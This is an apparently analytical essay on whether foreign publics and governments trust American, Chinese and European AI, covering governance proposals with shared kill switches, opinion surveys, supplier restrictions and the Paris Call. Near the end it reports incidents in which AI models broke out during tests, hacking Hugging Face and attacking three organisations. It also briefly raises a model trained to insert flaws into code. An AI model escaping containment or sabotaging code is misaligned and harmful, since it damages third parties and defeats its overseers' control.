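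The plan's physical safeguards might matter more than its votes. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model's weights and divide them among the nine founding countries, six of which would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These measures are meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once AGI exists. However, data centres normally need decrypted weights to run a model, so an American government might try to copy the weights after the founders had approved their use.

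American control of an international project has shrunk before. Forethought bases its plan on Intelsat, the consortium that built a global satellite network from 1964. The United States began with a 61% share under an interim agreement, which the members later renegotiated, and its share fell to well under half in the 1970s. Forethought's proposed treaty would also be temporary, expiring no later than five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. But giving up control of superintelligence would be a much larger sacrifice than giving up control of telephone satellites, and by the time the treaty was renegotiated, the United States might no longer need its partners' chips or money.

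Countries outside the founding group would get much less protection. If every country in the world were in good standing, Kenya, for example, would get roughly 0.06% of the equity for free. It would need more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board. It would also get cheap access to some models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The members would decide whether Kenya was in good standing.

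Forethought defends leaving most of humanity without much of a say by arguing that moving from one ruler to a government representing a hundred million people is a far bigger gain than moving from there to eight billion. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. A Kenyan could reply that the second gain looks larger to people who are still unrepresented after the first. And 31% is high enough to suggest that the founders' own democracies are not entirely secure.

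A shared project could frighten China more than an American one, because it would combine the resources of nine countries and aim for a monopoly. China could buy equity, but it would have to stop its own frontier training and depend on a project in which the United States had most of the votes.

### Open Global Investment

A second remedy would rely on property law, which may be less affected by elections than foreign policy is. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that companies build AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and governments worldwide, including rivals. In one version, a single American company leads, and any foreign country can own up to perhaps 20% of it. When a new president took office, the company would already have millions of owners, including many influential Americans who would lose money if the government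 seized it.

Bostrom compares this with nationalisation, which would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who live outside the United States. He uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. Worldwide share ownership has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92, while an American state project would have one of about 0.96, even if every American had an equal stake in it. Being more equal than that is a low standard, and he concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence. But a Kenyan pension fund could still own shares, whereas it could not own any part of a state project like the Manhattan Project.

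The main objection is that the host government could take over the company. Bostrom thinks AGI companies might be more vulnerable to this than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people and putting many others out of work. Forethought expects the host government to intervene in any private project that becomes nearly that powerful. The result would be a government project anyway, but one set up in a hurry and without foreign partners.

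American owners have more reason than foreign ones to expect that the US government will not take their property. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. But in January 2025 the Court unanimously upheld a law requiring the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or have the app banned. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies, nearly all of them democracies, froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets. They had strong reasons for doing so, but Chinese officials could see that property held in democratic countries is not safe in a conflict with those countries.

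The government can also take control of a company without taking ownership. As Bostrom notes, it can limit foreign investors' voting rights on security grounds and require companies to put government orders first. A foreign shareholder might keep receiving dividends while the Pentagon used the company's best model.

Bostrom suggests several defences. The company could place data centres and copies of its model weights abroad, governments could sign treaties protecting investors, and foreign countries could share a kill switch. In his design, each of these countries holds a cryptographic key and regularly sends a signed message to the American data centres, which keep running only while enough messages arrive. If nine countries held keys and the data centres needed at least four messages, at least six countries would have to stay silent to stop them. No single country could shut the project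 down or blackmail it by threatening to.

Such a switch doesn't depend on American voters or judges, but an American government would have to let foreigners install it and then leave it in place. That is more plausible before a company has a commanding lead than after. Copies of the weights abroad would be harder to take back, although each one is another target for thieves.

Even perfect protection for investors would not remove a rival's main fear. A Chinese state fund that owned 20% of the company could share in its profits and vote at its meetings, but it could not stop the US government from buying the company's products and using them against China. Bostrom accepts that China might continue its own project even if it were confident that the US would respect its shares. His proposal offers more to Kenya, which mainly risks missing out on the profits, than to China, which also has to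 worry about an attack.

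## What foreign publics say about trusting American, Chinese and European AI

On average, people abroad trust American and European AI more than Chinese AI, as we would expect if they could see that democracies' AI projects were safer. But the difference varies greatly from country to country, and in some places people trust China more. The main surveys have not asked people directly whether they expect another country's AI project to harm them. They have asked related questions, such as whether a government would regulate AI well or whether people trust a country's models.

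### Who people trust to regulate AI

In early 2025, Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries how much they trusted the United States, China, the EU and their own country to regulate the use of AI "effectively". *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 adults outside the United States and 3,605 Americans, all from nationally representative samples. The median share with at least some trust was 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

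Across the 25 countries, the EU leads the United States by 16 points and the United States leads China by 10. Regime type could not explain why the larger gap is between two democratic powers, but EU membership may explain part of it, because people in nine of the countries were rating an organisation their own country belongs to. In the other 16 countries, the EU's median falls to 48%, compared with about 42% for the United States and 30% for China. The EU's lead over the United States in those countries is about 6 points, roughly half the American lead over China.

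Even that result depends on counting the United States among the 16 countries. Without it, the medians are 53% for the EU, 41% for the United States and 32% for China, so the EU's lead over the United States is again larger than the United States' lead over China. Medians shift this much when few countries lie near the middle. Simple averages for the same 15 countries are 48% for the EU, 46% for the United States and 36% for China, and in eight of the 15, including India, Israel and Brazil, more people trusted the United States than the EU. There is no solid evidence that people outside the EU see a bigger difference between the EU and the United States than between the United States and China.

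The country figures are more informative than the medians.

| Country | Trust the EU | Trust the US | Trust China | American lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 54% | 70% | 22% | +48 |
| India | 44% | 64% | 27% | +37 |
| Japan | 43% | 41% | 7% | +34 |
| Germany | 71% | 33% | 23% | +10 |
| France | 47% | 21% | 17% | +4 |
| Kenya | 58% | 62% | 61% | +1 |
| Nigeria | 72% | 79% | 79% | 0 |
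| South Africa | 42% | 50% | 57% | −7 |
| Indonesia | 58% | 54% | 64% | −10 |
| Mexico | 35% | 24% | 38% | −14 |

In Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Indonesia, clear majorities trusted China to regulate AI. China was more widely trusted than the EU, the United States or both in nine of the 25 countries, and it came first of the three in four of them (Indonesia, South Africa, Mexico and Argentina). Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely read annual survey of the field, is therefore wrong about those nine countries when it says that China "consistently received the lowest ratings across countries".

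Many respondents knew little about AI. In Kenya 49% had heard or read nothing about it, and in Indonesia 43%. Their answers probably reflect their general opinion of each power, and Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI* shows a strong link between the two. In Turkey 57% of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 12% of those with an unfavourable view. For China, the Turkish figures were 55% and 21%. The same pattern held for China in all 25 countries and for the United States in the 24 others, as Pew did not make that comparison among Americans.

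The question also limits what the answers can show. A person could trust the EU to write good rules for ChatGPT without having any opinion about a European AI project. And a government might regulate AI effectively for its own citizens while using it against people in other countries.

Pew has since repeated the survey in more countries, polling more than 50,000 people in 37 countries between February and June 2026, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). The article reports that in a striking number of these countries, people trusted China more than the United States or the EU to regulate AI responsibly. Its examples are Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan, Sri Lanka, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Pew had not polled any of these places in 2025, so the results don't show that anyone changed their mind, but they show how much a global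 median depends on the choice of countries. The 2025 list had ten European countries and only two from South and Southeast Asia, and the median gave Greece the same weight as India.

### Trust in a country's models

Public First, a London consultancy, asked more directly about the technology in a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, published in June 2026. The poll covered eight advanced economies, including the United States, Japan and Germany, and seven emerging ones, including India, Nigeria and Vietnam, according to Zhang and Johnson in *AI becomes a top global concern*. They add that the firm has no connection with Public First Action, a political group that Anthropic backs.

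People trusted models from their own country most, followed by models from Japan and then the United States, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China’s AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* reports net trust, the percentage who trust a country's models minus the percentage who distrust them, as +22 for Japan, +16 for the United States and −8 for China, which ranked tenth.

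Public First did not poll China, so if the scores count all respondents equally, loyalty from their own citizens raised the American and Japanese scores but not the Chinese one. This can explain only a little of the 24-point gap between the American and Chinese scores. If the 15 national samples were the same size and Americans gave American models +60, the average in the other 14 countries would be about +13, only 3 points below the published score.

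A net score also doesn't show how divided people are. China would score −8 if 40% of people trusted its models and 48% distrusted them, but also if 10% trusted them, 18% distrusted them and most people had no opinion. The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, so the first case is probably closer to the truth.

Respondents did not simply trust whichever country they considered most advanced. In 11 of the 15 countries, they tended to rank China ahead of the United States in AI capability, and at least 40% did so in Canada, Britain and France. Few people outside Japan use Japanese models, so experience with them can't explain much of Japan's first place in trust. That ranking seems to reflect people's opinion of Japan more than their opinion of its AI.

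Among non-Americans, 19% said they did not trust an American model, yet most of this group were still using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. People risk little by using a chatbot to write a letter, so their use of these products is weak evidence about whether they would want their government to depend on an American supplier. More than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data in their own country.

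Familiarity affects answers about individual products too. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that 29% of respondents on average trusted ChatGPT, 18% trusted Google's Gemini and 12% each trusted Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Most other brands scored below 10%, mainly because few people had heard of them. A low score for a Chinese chatbot in such a survey may therefore mean that people don't know it.

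Public First also found that majorities in nearly every country supported a pause in AI development. People who want a pause may be more worried about accidents and job losses than about which government leads.

### Trust in how the great powers behave

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), a nine-country survey about military AI, addresses the fear of hostile use more closely. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,000 people online in each country in January 2026. In one question, which did not mention AI, respondents rated how far they trusted the United States, China and Russia to behave responsibly in the world. The table gives the average answers in five European democracies, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely).

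| Country | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2.92 | 2.67 | 1.95 |
| France | 2.76 | 2.51 | 2.08 |
| Germany | 2.61 | 2.59 | 2.11 |
| Italy | 3.01 | 3.14 | 2.62 |
| Spain | 3.07 | 3.59 | 2.59 |

All the averages are below 4, the middle of the scale. Germans rated the United States and China almost equally, and Spaniards rated China half a point higher. Germany and Spain are American allies, and their citizens could easily read about Chinese repression. But in January 2026 they were also reading about the American seizure of Venezuela's president and Trump's threats to take Greenland, so some of them might have answered differently a year or two earlier.

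China and Russia are both autocracies, yet in all five countries the gap between them is larger than the gap between the United States and China. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is the obvious explanation. Europeans seem to judge a power more by its conduct abroad than by its system of government, as critics of the case for a democratic lead say outsiders should.

Jungherr and colleagues found that distrust of the major powers was only very weakly linked to support for military AI, though they had expected distrustful people to support it more, as a defence against those powers. On a seven-point scale, each extra point of trust in the three powers was associated with only 0.02 points less support. Distrust of Russia was associated with more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, but trust in China had no clear relationship with support in any of the nine countries. A general belief that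 AI is beneficial predicted support far better. In every country, including China, people gave the least support to an AI system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

The survey covers mostly rich countries and doesn't measure African or Latin American opinion. It also can't show cause and effect, because the researchers questioned everyone at a single point in time.

*Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys of Americans and Chinese. Both publics trusted their own government most and the other's least, with the EU, technology companies and research institutes in between. In both countries, people who thought AI benefits society and who favoured international cooperation had more trust in many of these actors, including the rival government.

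### Whether regime type explains the differences

Li's American results could mean that Americans distrust China because it is an autocracy or because it is a rival. The Chinese results fit only the second explanation, because the government Chinese respondents trusted least was a democracy. But the Chinese state controls much of what its citizens read about the United States, and some respondents may have hesitated to criticise their own government to a pollster.

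Regime type alone can't explain why the American lead in Pew's 2025 survey was 48 points in Israel while China led by 14 in Mexico, since people in both countries were comparing the same democracy with the same autocracy. Relations with the two powers are a better explanation. Israel depends on American weapons, and India and Japan have territorial disputes with China. Pew interviewed Mexicans while Trump was threatening their exports with tariffs.

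Regime type could still explain part of the average American lead, which was about 10 points across the 24 foreign countries. But 15 of those countries are in NATO or are American allies in Asia and the Pacific. If we also exclude Israel and India, seven countries remain: Argentina, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa. They are the closest the survey has to a neutral audience, and they showed no preference for the democracy, with China leading by about 4 points on average. Seven countries are too few for a firm conclusion, however, and someone else might classify the countries differently.

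People in the same country also disagree in ways that regime type can't explain. In Australia, 53% of people on the political right trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 15% on the left. Pew found that the right was also more trusting in most of the European countries it surveyed. The interviews took place around the start of Trump's second term, so some of this trust may be in Trump rather than in American institutions, and the next president could lose it. In Spain, 54% of adults under 35 trusted China to regulate AI, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

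An experiment can separate the effects of regime type and friendship between countries by varying each independently. In a pilot, Zhang and Zu, in *International Competition and Technological Preferences*, asked 199 Americans whether their government should encourage or restrict a technology that was becoming popular. They varied whether the technology was AI or an electric vehicle, how advanced it was, and whether its owner was American or foreign. For foreign owners, they also varied whether the owner's country was a friend or a competitor of the United States and whether that country held free and fair elections.

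Their regression results imply the following levels of support relative to an American technology. The answers had a standard deviation of 1.10 points.

| Owner's country | Democracy | Not a democracy |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | −0.42 | −1.05 |
| Competitor | −0.47 | −0.39 |

Being a democracy raised support by 0.63 points if the country was a friend and made almost no difference if it was a competitor. Taken at face value, this suggests that Americans give a foreign country credit for being democratic only when they already see it as a friend. If people in China or Kenya think the same way, the fact that the United States is a democracy would do little to reassure those who don't regard it as a friend.

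The pilot is much too weak to support that conclusion. With so few respondents, the difference between 0.63 and −0.08 could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing (0.04) to 1.38. The pattern also depends on an odd result: respondents liked technology from a friendly autocracy far less than technology from a competing one. Zhang and Zu's table of averages points the other way, with friends' technology about 0.3 points more popular than competitors'. One of the two tables probably has its labels reversed. If the regression table does, the finding is reversed too, and democracy would help competitors but not friends.

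Zhang and Zu plan to survey 2,200 people in the United States and 2,200 in China, which should answer the question for those two publics. Their pilot tested only Americans, as did the experiment on foreign leaders' threats. A version in Kenya, Brazil or Indonesia would better show what people in uninvolved countries think, because respondents there would not be choosing between their own country and its rival.

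### Trust in AI and in one's own government

Some widely quoted figures on "trust in AI" don't measure trust in any particular country's AI. *Democracy and AI Acceptance* (Kiss and Rosa-García, 2025) uses a survey of 48,340 adults in 47 countries and finds that people in more democratic countries trust and accept AI less. Democracy here refers to the respondents' own political system, whoever made the AI. After controls for income, education, knowledge of AI and other differences, a country five points higher on EIU's ten-point democracy index scored roughly 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on seven-point scales of acceptance and perceived trustworthiness. After the same controls, the result for trust itself was no longer statistically significant. Kiss and Rosa-García warn that these are correlations among only 47 countries, and that the online samples may differ in who took part.

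That finding still affects how to read the other polls. If people in some countries are more trusting of AI in general, they may give high marks to everyone involved with it. Nigerians did so in Pew's survey, where at least 72% trusted each of the three powers. 79% trusted China, but this doesn't show that they prefer it, since the same share trusted the United States.

In Ipsos' 2025 survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, an average of 54% trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, ranging from 31% in the United States to 81% in Singapore. Americans' low trust does not show that their government is the least trustworthy of the 30, because an opposition party and a free press publicise its failures, and trust also differs by party. In Pew's survey, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Ipsos'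 *The British reserve* reports that in 2026 an average of 47% across 32 countries trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data, but the question did not distinguish American companies from Chinese ones.

Pew and Ipsos asked similar questions about people's own governments in the spring of 2025 and got very different answers in some countries. In Argentina, 33% trusted their country to regulate AI in Pew's survey and 61% in Ipsos's. In Hungary, the figures were 56% and 33%. Pew asked about regulating "effectively" and Ipsos about regulating "responsibly", and they recruited respondents differently. Gaps this large make it unreliable to compare one pollster's figure for China with another's for the United States. Comparing the two countries within a single survey is more reliable because the same people answered the same question about both.

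## How foreign governments choose between American and Chinese AI

Governments' choices of AI supplier should be better evidence of trust than opinion polls, because a government that chooses badly can lose money, secrets or a service that its hospitals rely on, while people answering a poll risk nothing. These choices are still hard to interpret, because governments also care about price, quality and what their allies will think.

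As an invented example, suppose a ministry can buy an American system for $10 million or a Chinese one for $6 million. It thinks there is a 5% chance that the American supplier will cause it $50 million of harm, and a 10% chance that the Chinese supplier will. Including expected harm, the American system costs $12.5 million and the Chinese one $11 million, so the ministry buys the Chinese system even though it thinks that supplier is twice as likely to harm it. For a military network, where the harm might be $500 million, the totals with the same prices and probabilities are $35 million for the American system and $56 million for the Chinese one, so it buys the American system.

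A purchase shows only whether the buyer valued the difference in trust more than the difference in price. Rules that keep a supplier out of sensitive systems are better evidence of which suppliers a government trusts, because a government that adopts them gives up a cheaper product to be safer.

### The test for 5G suppliers

Governments first made a supplier's home regime a formal test when they were buying equipment for 5G mobile networks. The largest manufacturer was Huawei, a Chinese company. The United States argued that Beijing could use Huawei's equipment to spy, which Huawei denied. In May 2019, officials from more than 30 countries met in Prague to discuss the problem. *The Prague Proposals* (Prague 5G Security Conference, 2019), the chairman's conclusions from the meeting, advised governments to consider how far a foreign state could influence a supplier, "notably in relation to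 its model of governance". The proposals were not binding and, as Mobile Europe noted, did not name any company.

The EU was more explicit that October. Its risk assessment, which ChinaFile quotes, warned about suppliers from countries "where there are no legislative or democratic checks and balances in place". The concern is that a company in such a country has no independent court to turn to if an intelligence agency orders it to hand over data. In January 2020 the EU published a "toolbox" that advised member states to restrict high-risk suppliers and keep them out of the most sensitive parts of their networks.

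According to 5G Observatory's *5G cybersecurity toolbox implementation*, 21 member states had passed laws that allowed such restrictions and three more were preparing them, but by June 2023 only ten had imposed any. Sweden banned Huawei from its 5G networks in 2020, while Germany waited until 2024 to agree a gradual removal with its operators, and Spain later bought Huawei equipment to store police wiretaps. *5G roll-out in the EU*, a report by the EU's auditors, attributes such differences to each country making its own assessment of suppliers and to some operators having chosen theirs before the toolbox existed.

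Britain's treatment of Huawei shows that factors other than a supplier country's political system can influence these decisions. In January 2020 Britain allowed Huawei to supply up to 35% of the less sensitive parts of its networks. Six months later it ordered all Huawei equipment removed by 2027. China's political system had not changed in between, but new American sanctions had cut Huawei off from the chips it used, and British officials no longer thought they could vouch for its products.

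The test was also easy for the United States, which had no major competitor to Huawei. Under the Prague Proposals, governments should also consider whether a supplier's country has an adequacy decision on data protection. The United States lost its adequacy decision 14 months later in Schrems II. A follow-up statement, the Prague 5G Security Conference's *The Prague Proposals* (2021), appeals to shared "democratic values" but warns against depending on a single country for telecoms technology. In AI and cloud computing, that country would be the United States for most of Europe.

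In January 2026 the European Commission proposed rules on high-risk suppliers that would cover 18 industries, according to Strand Consult's *European Commission’s Proposal Wants to Secure Telecom and 17 Other Critical Industries*.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States in late January 2025. Governments elsewhere began restricting it within days.

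| Authority | What it did in 2025 | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data regulator | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | Privacy law, which DeepSeek said did not apply to it |
| Taiwan's government | Banned it from public bodies | Data could leak to China |
| Australia's government | Removed it from official systems | An unacceptable security risk |
| Dutch government | Told civil servants not to use the app | China has an offensive cyber programme against the Netherlands |
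| South Korea's data regulator | Suspended new downloads for about ten weeks | Weak privacy protection, including transfers of data without consent |
| Berlin's data regulator | Asked Apple and Google to consider removing the app | Unlawful transfers of data to China |
| Czech government | Banned it from public administration | Poor data protection, and China's legal and political environment |

The Czech decision comes closest to a test of regime type. The country's cybersecurity agency objected partly to the political system that DeepSeek is subject to. The Berlin regulator raised a similar objection under data law, arguing that Chinese authorities have extensive access to companies' data and that Europeans have no effective legal remedy in China. European judges had used much the same reasoning against the United States in Schrems II.

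Other governments avoided the subject of democracy or used a different test. Australia's home affairs minister called his government's approach "country-agnostic". The Dutch rule depends on what a country does to the Netherlands, so it would cover a hostile democracy but not a friendly autocracy. The Italian regulator had also blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023. In South Korea, DeepSeek's app, unavailable since February, returned in April because the company had revised its privacy policy, not because China had become more democratic.

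Most of these authorities worried about where users' data would go, and few said much about how the model behaves. The American tests in which DeepSeek's model complied with most malicious requests came out only in September. The Czech agency exempted DeepSeek's open models if users ran them locally without contacting the company's servers, and India's government announced plans to host them on Indian servers. Local hosting keeps data from reaching Beijing, but it would not help if a developer had trained a model to insert flaws into code. Governments that accept local hosting must therefore either consider that unlikely or expect to catch the flaws.

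India's finance ministry told its staff in January 2025 not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices, because both could expose confidential documents. The ministry did not exempt ChatGPT, although its supplier is based in a democracy.

### Who buys facial recognition from China and the United States

Trade data can show whether autocracies and democracies choose different suppliers. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compiles facial recognition deals from 2008 to 2021. Its data come from the sources for a report on AI surveillance by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, as well as company websites, news reports and a commercial list of 2,878 facial recognition companies. Software identified likely deals, and research assistants checked them.

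Researchers found 1,636 deals, of which Chinese companies made 250 and American companies 215. Autocracies and weak democracies were the buyers in 44% of the Chinese deals and 24% of the American ones. The researchers classified countries by their Polity scores, which run from −10 to 10, and counted those scoring 7 or more as mature democracies.

Those shares could reflect who trades with whom, so Beraja and colleagues compared facial recognition with other advanced technologies, such as robotics. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy facial recognition from China, but China's other high-technology exports did not show the same bias. Unlike mature democracies, autocracies and weak democracies also bought more facial recognition from China in years with more unrest, which the researchers measured from news reports of events such as protests and violence.

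A government that buys cameras during protests presumably trusts the supplier to deliver them and not to object to how they are used. That doesn't show that the government trusts China's intentions in general, and the protesters the cameras identify have no say in the purchase. Beraja and colleagues mention other possible reasons for buying from China, including the hope of attracting Chinese development money, Chinese export subsidies, and American and European restrictions on sales, which may leave some governments without a Western supplier.

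Akın Ünver and Arhan Ertan compared countries' political systems with their imports of AI and related technology from the United States and China in the 2010s. They found that a country's political system helped predict its imports from the United States but not from China. They also found that the democratic decline often blamed on Chinese AI occurred among buyers of American AI.

Beraja and colleagues' own averages for the world's 100 largest economies make the two studies easier to reconcile.

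| Average number of facial recognition deals per country | From China | From the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 48 mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| 52 weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 |

Mature democracies made three times as many deals with American companies as other countries did, while other countries made only about 1.4 times as many deals with Chinese companies as mature democracies did. Regime type therefore predicts deals with American companies much better than deals with Chinese ones, as Ünver and Ertan found. Because they studied more than facial recognition, their results could hide a pattern that exists only in that technology.

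The two studies still disagree about whether Chinese exports favour autocracies, and simple counts of deals don't resolve this. The averages in the table imply that about 60% of Chinese deals were with weak democracies and autocracies, but the paper's headline figure is 44%, which would mean most were with mature democracies. The comparison with other technologies and the timing of purchases are better evidence for Beraja and colleagues' conclusion. But their data come largely from companies' announcements, give small and large deals equal weight, and end before the release of ChatGPT.

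Neither study suggests that autocracies value a supplier's democratic institutions. Autocracies have as much reason as democracies to fear foreign spying, so if American courts and newspapers made American products safer for all foreign buyers, autocracies should want those products too. Autocratic rulers may instead worry that a democracy would help their opponents or stop selling to them after a crackdown.

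### How democracies guard against the United States

Many of the democracies that restrict Chinese technology are also trying to depend less on American companies, but they still rely on them heavily. Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, estimated in 2025 that Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about 70% of the European cloud market and European companies about 15%.

One worry is that the US government could demand Europeans' data. In June 2025 a French senator asked Microsoft's head of legal affairs in France whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's agreement. He said he could not, but that no such transfer had ever happened. The other worry is that the US government could cut off a service. The chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States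 imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

Governments have responded in several ways:

- France announced in January 2026 that its civil servants would replace Zoom and Microsoft Teams with a French video service by 2027. Its defence ministry also made an agreement to use Mistral's models on infrastructure under French control.
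- The EU planned to put €20 billion into very large AI data centres.
- South Korea chose five domestic teams in August 2025 to develop its own models.
- Canada set aside up to C$2 billion to expand its domestic computing capacity for AI.

Distrust is not the only reason for these programmes, because they also subsidise local companies, which politicians like to do anyway. They reduce dependence only in part, since most of the new data centres will need American chips. But France chose Mistral because it wanted a supplier that Washington could not give orders to, not for its published record on safety, which was the worst of nine companies in the AI Safety Index.

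European officials also want to check American companies' safety work for themselves. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic said that Claude had attacked three organisations after reaching the internet during tests. Reuters reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) that the European Commission was already discussing the incidents with both companies by 1 August. In October the Commission sent them formal requests for information. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026).

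Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It may not have the legal power to act, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly, but lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

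These plans do not show that American laboratories are more dangerous than Chinese ones. The Commission could ask about the incidents because the companies had disclosed them, and it cannot investigate an accident that a laboratory in Hangzhou has kept secret. If regulators punish only the companies that report accidents, other companies will disclose less.

### What Washington and Beijing offer developing countries

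Developing countries have less money to build their own systems, so they often choose between American and Chinese offers. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his officials to promote exports of complete packages of American AI, from chips to applications. One stated aim was to reduce other countries' dependence on technology from America's adversaries. Three days later, China's premier proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and Beijing has promised developing countries training and technical help.

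| | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly closed models on the companies' servers | Mostly open models that anyone can download |
| Hardware | The best chips, if Washington permits the sale | Huawei equipment, sometimes with state loans |
| If relations break down | Access to the models can end at once | Downloaded models keep working, but support for hardware may stop |
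| Main risk to the buyer's data | US agencies can compel American companies to hand it over | Chinese agencies can demand data from services run by Chinese companies |

Governments can accept both American and Chinese projects. Kenya used a Chinese loan for a data centre that Huawei built at Konza, a planned technology city near Nairobi. In 2024, Microsoft and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, announced a $1 billion project for another Kenyan data centre. This mix is consistent with the surveys in which Kenyans trusted the two powers about equally, but the government may also just be taking whatever finance it can get.

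Singapore is a close security partner of the United States, but its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a new version of its Southeast Asian language model in 2025. Qwen handled the region's languages well, and because its weights are open, Singapore could use it without sending data to Alibaba or placing much trust in the Chinese government.

American pressure also affects these decisions. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI system that would use Huawei chips. Her office withdrew the statement the next day, shortly after Washington warned that using such chips could break American export rules. The United Arab Emirates, an autocracy, chose the American side. G42, an Emirati AI company, wanted American chips that China could not match, and it agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. Neither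 case shows which government Malaysians or Emiratis expect to treat them better.

Washington's willingness to supply the Emirates suggests that it does not always judge other countries by regime type either. In February 2025, France accepted an Emirati plan to invest €30 billion to €50 billion in a French data centre campus. An investor has less control over a network than an equipment supplier does, but a government that considered all autocracies untrustworthy would have hesitated.

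### Who signed the Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted the launch of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that governments and companies could sign together. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The Canadian list was still open to new signatories, which probably explains the difference.

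Neither the United States nor China is on either list of signatories to the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but Google, Meta and all the Chinese developers did not. Most of the governments that signed are democracies, but one, Bahrain, is a monarchy whose king appoints the government. The countries with the most to lose from limits did not join, as was also the case with autonomous weapons.

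The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. These promises would be useful to other countries because the most powerful models are often unavailable outside the company. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a shared public repository. A regulator in Sierra Leone, the only African signatory, could use such a repository even if the country's AI market were too small for the regulator to demand its own reports.

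The Paris Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and developers need to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". In September more than 20 leaders had asked for much more, including compulsory safety tests and possibly a UN-backed institution, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version list verification among the areas where results are urgent, but the Canadian version leaves it out.

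Foreign governments have promises from three of the leading American developers but not from the US government, which can give those companies orders. If it ordered OpenAI to keep a dangerous incident secret on national security grounds, the commitment the company signed in Paris would give Canada or Japan no legal way to learn about it.
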